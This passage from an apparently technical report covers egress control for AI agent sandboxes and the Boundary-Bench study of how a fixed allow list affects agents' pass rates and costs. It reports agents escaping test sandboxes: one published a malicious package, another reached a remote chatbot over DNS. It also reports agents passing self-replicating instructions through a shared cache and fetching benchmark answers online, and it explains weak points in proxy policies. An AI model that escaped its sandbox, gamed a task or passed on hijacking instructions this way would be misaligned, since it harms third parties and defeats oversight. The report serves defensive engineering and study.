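A policy switch must also apply to connections that are already open. A program that connected to github.com during setup may keep the connection for later requests, and a firewall that checks only new connections, like Google's Kubernetes rules, would let it continue. Avalon-M1's proxy closes every connection that began under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply from the other end. The command that requests the switch finishes only when the new policy is in force, so the environment can't accidentally start the agent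 before then.

The switch doesn't affect files, so anything downloaded during setup stays in the sandbox. This is why Zarov and colleagues had to clean the version histories separately.

### Checking that the block holds

A network policy can be correct as written but not enforced. According to Willison, in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. The evaluation's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the partner running the evaluation had misunderstood each other. In one case Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's scanners had it removed.

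A short test before the agent started, like the probes in *Permission Denied*, would have exposed the misunderstanding. For the `samplelib` task, the operator could send the six requests in the table and compare the results, then look up an unlisted name in DNS. Testing the permitted requests is worthwhile too, because a proxy that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden requests.

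An agent with administrator rights, as in Avalon-M1's sandbox, could replace the tools that run the test, so a result from inside the sandbox is trustworthy only before the agent's first command. After that, the operator has to rely on the proxy's records.

### What TLS inspection costs

To apply the rules for `samplelib`, the proxy has to stand in for the real server. It presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, checks it, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the registry.

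The program will accept the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that signed it. As Tuist found, the operator may have to install that authority's certificate separately for different programming tools. If it is missing, the resulting failure is easy to mistake for a host missing from the allow list.

If a program accepts only one particular certificate, the operator has to either stop using the program or exempt the host it connects to from inspection. The operator can then control access to that host only with a domain rule. If files.pythonhosted.org were exempt, rule 2 would have nothing to match, and the agent could download the corrected library.

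The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because a flaw in it can expose every secret that passes through. Anyone who obtains the private key it uses to sign certificates can impersonate any website to the machines that trust its certificates. Tuist limits this risk to one sandbox by creating a separate certificate authority for each session. The proxy must also verify the real server's certificate, because the program inside the sandbox no longer can.

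These drawbacks are smaller in training than on a developer's computer. The operator builds the sandbox image and can install the certificate in advance, and a training task shouldn't need real credentials. A developer's machine has dozens of programs that someone else chose and live passwords for many services. It makes sense that Avalon-M1 decrypts all traffic it might permit, while Claude Code's local sandbox relays traffic without inspecting it unless the operator asks for inspection.

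### Rules that name the program as well as the host

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, reduces the amount of inspection by also checking which program opened a connection. According to NVIDIA's undated *Default Policy Reference*, each block of the policy pairs destinations with programs, and the proxy permits a connection only if its program and destination are in the same block. A policy can thus let git reach github.com while refusing curl, a general tool for web requests.

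The default policy has 24 destination entries. The proxy decrypts traffic for three of them and relays traffic for the other 21 without decrypting it. One of the three covers git's connections to github.com, where the rules permit the two requests git needs to clone and fetch, but not the one it needs to push. Restricting HTTP methods alone couldn't allow fetches while blocking pushes.

However, github.com appears again in the block for installing Python packages, where the proxy doesn't inspect it:

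| Program | Access to github.com | What the policy permits there |
|---|---|---|
| git | Inspected | Cloning and fetching from any repository, but no pushes |
| Python, pip and uv (another package installer) | Relayed without inspection | Any request |
| curl | None | Nothing |

The ban on pushes therefore applies to git, not to the whole sandbox. To give the agent read-only access to GitHub, an operator also has to inspect or remove the Python entry.

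Pairing works best for programs with one job, such as git, because you can tell a good deal about a connection's purpose from the program that opened it. Python and Node, however, run whatever script they receive. The default policy lets Node connect to Anthropic's API because Claude Code may run on it, but a script from a malicious package would also appear to the proxy as Node. The policy also permits any request to that API, so pairing doesn't add the check on accounts that Cowork lacked.

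Identifying a program by its location also depends on filesystem isolation. OpenShell makes the system directory that contains git read-only, so the agent can't replace git with another program. Several of the permitted Python programs are in a directory the agent can write to, so their location is much weaker evidence of what they are. A rule based on which program is running would be nearly useless in Avalon-M1's sandbox, where the agents have administrator rights. Zarov and colleagues' rules depend only on the request, which the proxy can inspect directly.

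Pairing programs with hosts also creates maintenance work. NVIDIA's default policy supports Claude Code fully, OpenCode partly and Codex not at all, so anyone who wants to run Codex has to write a complete policy listing its programs and hosts. The benefit is that a package's installation script can't use curl to download something, even from a host that npm or pip can reach.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

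Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sees the July incident as a warning about agents well outside test environments. Willison quotes his argument that the incident contained both halves of a worm: text that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the text on to others. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green then asks the reader to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache, and different people's personal assistants in place of the test runs.

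The argument is strong against any design that relies on isolating each agent separately. A sandbox limits what one agent can reach, but it doesn't check whether something the agent is allowed to read was written by another, hijacked agent. According to Green, OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test.

The designs above solve much of this problem for build tools. A package mirror still works if it refuses uploads, and a rule that permits only GET requests for named paths leaves agents little room to write to one another. But a personal assistant that could read email and never send it would be much less useful, so that shared channel has to stay open and needs another protection, such as a person who approves outgoing messages.

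Even in test environments, the blocks have to cover routes other than web traffic. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. Rules on hosts, paths and methods would not have applied to those lookups.

People who study the incident disagree about whether it was mainly a failure of security or of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped in the same way, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it also first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded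 that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the security and alignment communities.

Avalon-M1's audits suggest that both sides are partly right. When Zarov and colleagues removed the answers from version history, some agents went to GitHub for them. Better rules closed that route too, but agents kept looking for others because they were trained to get a high score, so an operator who relies on containment alone has to find every route before the agents do.

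There is little evidence yet on how well per-request policies withstand attacks by agents. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the surrounding platform in 25 environments and found no case of one obtaining credentials. But they deliberately used a model well behind the frontier, and their proxy is a complicated program that every agent with network access can reach. The same was true of OpenAI's mirror, and the agents there were far more capable.

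## What a fixed allow list costs coding agents in Boundary-Bench

Even when nobody attacks, an egress policy blocks some downloads that an agent needs for legitimate work. SplitBench's results suggest that this problem is small, but each SplitBench task has its own list of domains. A company that applies one list to every project should expect a larger problem. Boundary-Bench, the benchmark from the August 2026 study *Permission Denied*, measures how much larger. Its list has 205 domains, and the researchers deliberately didn't adjust it to suit the tasks.

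### Twelve agents, 89 tasks and three policies

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line work such as compiling a program from source or setting up a git server. Version 2.1 repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, nine of them because something outside the benchmark had changed since its release (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

The researchers tested 12 pairings of a model with agent software. They ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four open-weight models in an agent called Terminus-2. Each pairing attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in all.

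| Policy | Administrator rights | Where the agent can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Anywhere | Open |
| Non-root | No | Wherever an ordinary account can | Open, except for the sandbox provider's control ports |
| NIST-derived high | No, with extra barriers to regaining them | Project, temporary and cache directories | 205 domains and the agent vendor's own address |

The strictest level is named after NIST, the US standards agency, whose catalog of security controls the researchers used as a guide. They adapted the level's domain list from the default list for Claude Code on the web.

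Even at the strictest level, agents can read files outside the directories they can write to, so the filesystem limit protects against tampering but not disclosure. If the sandbox held a cloud credential file that the agent's account could open, only the network limit would guard against the agent sending its contents out.

### Testing the restrictions before each run

Boundary-Bench runs probes in each sandbox before the task's clock starts, testing both forbidden and permitted operations. Some probes try to bypass a restriction indirectly, such as by connecting from a child process or to a bare IP address.

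If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the attempt and start again in a new sandbox, so a broken restriction never counts against the agent. If they can't set up a restriction, they don't go ahead with the run.

Liu and colleagues use a narrower test in training. At startup, each sandbox tries to connect to three addresses from which cloud servers fetch their configuration, and the run fails if any connection succeeds. This test would detect a missing network policy, but not a proxy that permits too many domains or one that blocks the package registry.

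Anthropic's example container for Claude Code also checks its firewall rules at startup. The firewall allows outbound DNS and SSH connections by design, so a successful check confirms that the rules work as written, but not that they block every outbound route.

### Lost tasks and higher bills

Every pairing passed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level. Pass rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows six of the 12 pairings. Its last column is the cost of one benchmark run divided by the number of tasks passed.

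| Model | Success, control → strictest | Cost of 89 tasks | Cost increase | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | 167.3% | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | 29.2% | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% → 67.8% | $316.44 → $375.30 | 18.6% | $4.50 → $6.22 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% → 54.7% | $24.93 → $36.62 | 46.9% | $0.39 → $0.75 |
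| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | 16.0% | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | 21.4% | $1.74 → $2.82 |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost and nearly the largest drop in success. A company choosing an agent for a restricted environment therefore needs to test both success and cost under its own policy.

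Much of Grok's cost increase comes from seven of the 89 tasks, which the policy makes impossible at the strictest level. Six require changes to system directories, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked site. Grok spent about $48 on these seven in each pass through the benchmark, compared with a little over $1 without restrictions. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68%. The agents received only ordinary system errors, such as a bare HTTP 403 for a blocked domain. Avalon-M1's proxy gives the reason for each refusal, which might help an agent recognize an impossible task sooner, but Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

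The other 82 tasks can all be solved at the strictest level. The benchmark's official solution passed unchanged for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32. For five of those 32, they also had to correct the benchmark's check, for example because it looked for a tool only where an agent without administrator rights couldn't install it.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
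|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures came from running out of time and 37% from wrong solutions. The agents almost never gave up sooner. Successful runs with restrictions used 26% more tokens and took 13% more time than the same pairing's successful runs on the same task without them.

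Some of the wrong solutions were partly correct. One task asks the agent to install an R statistics library and estimate some averages. The agents' estimates passed the benchmark's checks in 34 of the 36 runs at the strictest level. However, each agent had specified the library's location only in its own script, so the checks that opened a new R session failed every time.

The number of timeouts also depends on how much time the benchmark allows. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. With that limit, some of the Boundary-Bench runs that timed out might have succeeded, but at a high cost. An operator who tightens a policy should also raise time and spending limits, or the agent may fail at tasks it could have finished.

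### How much came from losing administrator rights

Each policy adds restrictions to the one before, so the difference between successive results shows roughly which restrictions caused the loss. On the 82 solvable tasks, success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost administrator rights but kept open internet access. It fell by another 1.8 points when the strictest policy added the domain list, the read-only directories and the extra barriers to regaining those rights. Four of the 12 pairings did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the middle one, probably by chance.

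The added restrictions had a larger effect on cost. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the average cost was 1.75 times the control level under the policy without administrator rights and 2.59 times under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, the average cost stayed close to the control level under both policies.

The 1.8 points include the effect of the read-only directories, so they don't isolate the effect of the allow list. The order in which the researchers added restrictions may also hide part of the allow list's effect. Many official solutions install packages with `apt-get`, which needs administrator rights. These commands already fail at the middle level, so blocking the servers they would have contacted adds no new failures. If the researchers had restricted the network first, more of the loss might have appeared at that step.

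The 32 tasks account for 83.5% of the added failures, and identifying them did not require running an agent. An operator can do a similar check by running a project's existing build script under the new policy. If the script breaks, an agent will probably need more time and money on that project, or the policy needs another entry.

### Finding the same package on a permitted host

In 36 of the 89 tasks, the official solution needs at least one outside host. These solutions use 30 domains in total, of which only nine were on the allow list. The other 21 stayed off the list, but only one task became impossible because of the network alone. That task is to count the tokens in a dataset, which requires a file available only from Hugging Face's own servers.

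At least 13 runs at the strictest level passed that task anyway by submitting the exact number, probably from memory.

For the other tasks, the researchers found an equivalent source on a permitted host:

| What the task needs | Blocked source | Permitted source |
|---|---|---|
| R library for statistical sampling | CRAN, the main archive of R packages | Ubuntu's package servers |
| Text recognition software | Debian's package servers | conda-forge, a community package collection |
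| Language model weights | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's older storage on amazonaws.com |
| Protein structures | A protein database's own site | An archive copy on amazonaws.com |
| Training images | The dataset's usual host | A copy on GitHub |

The agents found some of these substitutes themselves. On the R task, the proxy refused requests to CRAN in 31 of the 36 runs. The agents then tried other R mirrors until they found the library on Ubuntu's servers. In a larger sample of 100 runs per condition on each of two tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna cost about three times as much at the strictest level, almost entirely because it had to rebuild tools from source or find substitute data. Its success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

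Using a permitted substitute doesn't violate the policy, but it can make a build less trustworthy. Whoever uploads a copy of a dataset to GitHub controls what it contains. The researchers compared several of their downloads with known hashes, much as Nix does, but an agent may skip that step when it has already spent half its time looking for the file. If a project legitimately needs CRAN, permitting it is safer than leaving the agent to find a stranger's copy of a CRAN package.

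The availability of substitutes also depends on how broad the allow list is. Two of the five in the table are on amazonaws.com and another is on GitHub, so the entries that keep the policy from hindering agents more are also places an attacker could send stolen data. A list of only specific storage areas would probably hinder agents more than Boundary-Bench found.

A list that a team maintains might hinder agents less than a fixed one. In July, Anthropic's default list for cloud environments omitted CRAN, Hugging Face and Debian's servers, but developers could add domains to it. A team that works in R would probably add CRAN after the first failed build. The agents in Boundary-Bench had to work around its absence every time because their list was fixed.

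### Refusals without an attacker

Boundary-Bench also reports how often the restrictions refused an operation. Complete records exist for 2,051 of the 3,204 runs at the strictest level, and 675 of those 2,051 runs contained at least one refusal.

| What the policy refused | Runs with a refusal | Total refusals | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | 500 | 5,250 | 90.5% |
| Use of administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 6.8% |
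| Writing to a protected file or directory | 158 | 158 | 2.7% |

Repeated attempts inflate the network's 90.5% share of refusals. Runs with any network refusals averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with a filesystem refusal had exactly one each. An estimated 62% of the network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already blocked. The agent may not have chosen to make many of these attempts, since package installers retry failed downloads automatically. Without the repeats, the network's share would be about 78%.

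Refusals are also an unreliable guide to why a run failed. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, 66.2% of runs without a refusal passed, compared with 46.7% of runs with one. The blocked requests may have caused some of the failures, but harder tasks could also lead agents to try more things and fail more often. An agent that expects a block and avoids it leaves no refusal in the records, even if the workaround uses up its time.

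Although the study had no attacker, the proxy refused network access in 24% of the runs with complete records. A security team that treated every refusal as possible data theft would spend most of its time investigating package downloads. Grouping repeated requests and checking the command that made them, as Copilot's warnings allow, would make an unexpected upload easier to find.

### Separating the cost of egress control

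The total loss at the strictest level comes from three kinds of restriction together, not from egress control alone. To isolate the effect of the domain list, the researchers could add two policies to the three they tested, one with only the list and one with every restriction except the list. Comparing the first with the control would show the loss the list causes when an agent has full rights. Comparing the second with the strictest level would show the loss the list adds once the other restrictions are in place. The two policies would take another 6,408 runs. Testing all eight combinations of network, filesystem and privilege limits would also separate the effect of the filesystem limits from that of the privilege limits, but would take 25,632 runs in total.

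The domain list should vary too. The same tasks could run with the 205 domains, with the 21 missing domains added, and with only a package mirror. This would show whether the drop in performance comes from having a list at all or from the domains it leaves out. Some runs should have much longer time limits, to distinguish tasks that the policy slows down from those it prevents.

Such an experiment also has to keep agents from finding the answers online. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents most often exploited the benchmark by finding its solutions on the internet. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of coding agents in which 63% of one frontier model's successes on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, came from retrieving the published fix. If some of Boundary-Bench's unrestricted runs passed this way, a policy that blocked the solutions would seem to hinder legitimate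 work when it had only prevented cheating. The effect may be small, since the strictest level still permits GitHub, but the study doesn't measure it.

Boundary-Bench also doesn't measure security, so its results can't show how much protection an operator gains in exchange for the lost tasks and higher bills. A combined experiment could put a fake secret in each sandbox, give the agent a file with a hidden instruction to send the secret out, and record whether the secret arrives and whether the agent finishes its work. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, made a small comparison of this kind and observed no harm with the network closed, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

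The results may also change with newer models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September, above the 83.9% that Boundary-Bench's best pairing reached without restrictions. A more capable agent might find substitutes faster, but standard scores don't test this, because Terminal-Bench still allowed open internet access in version 3.0.
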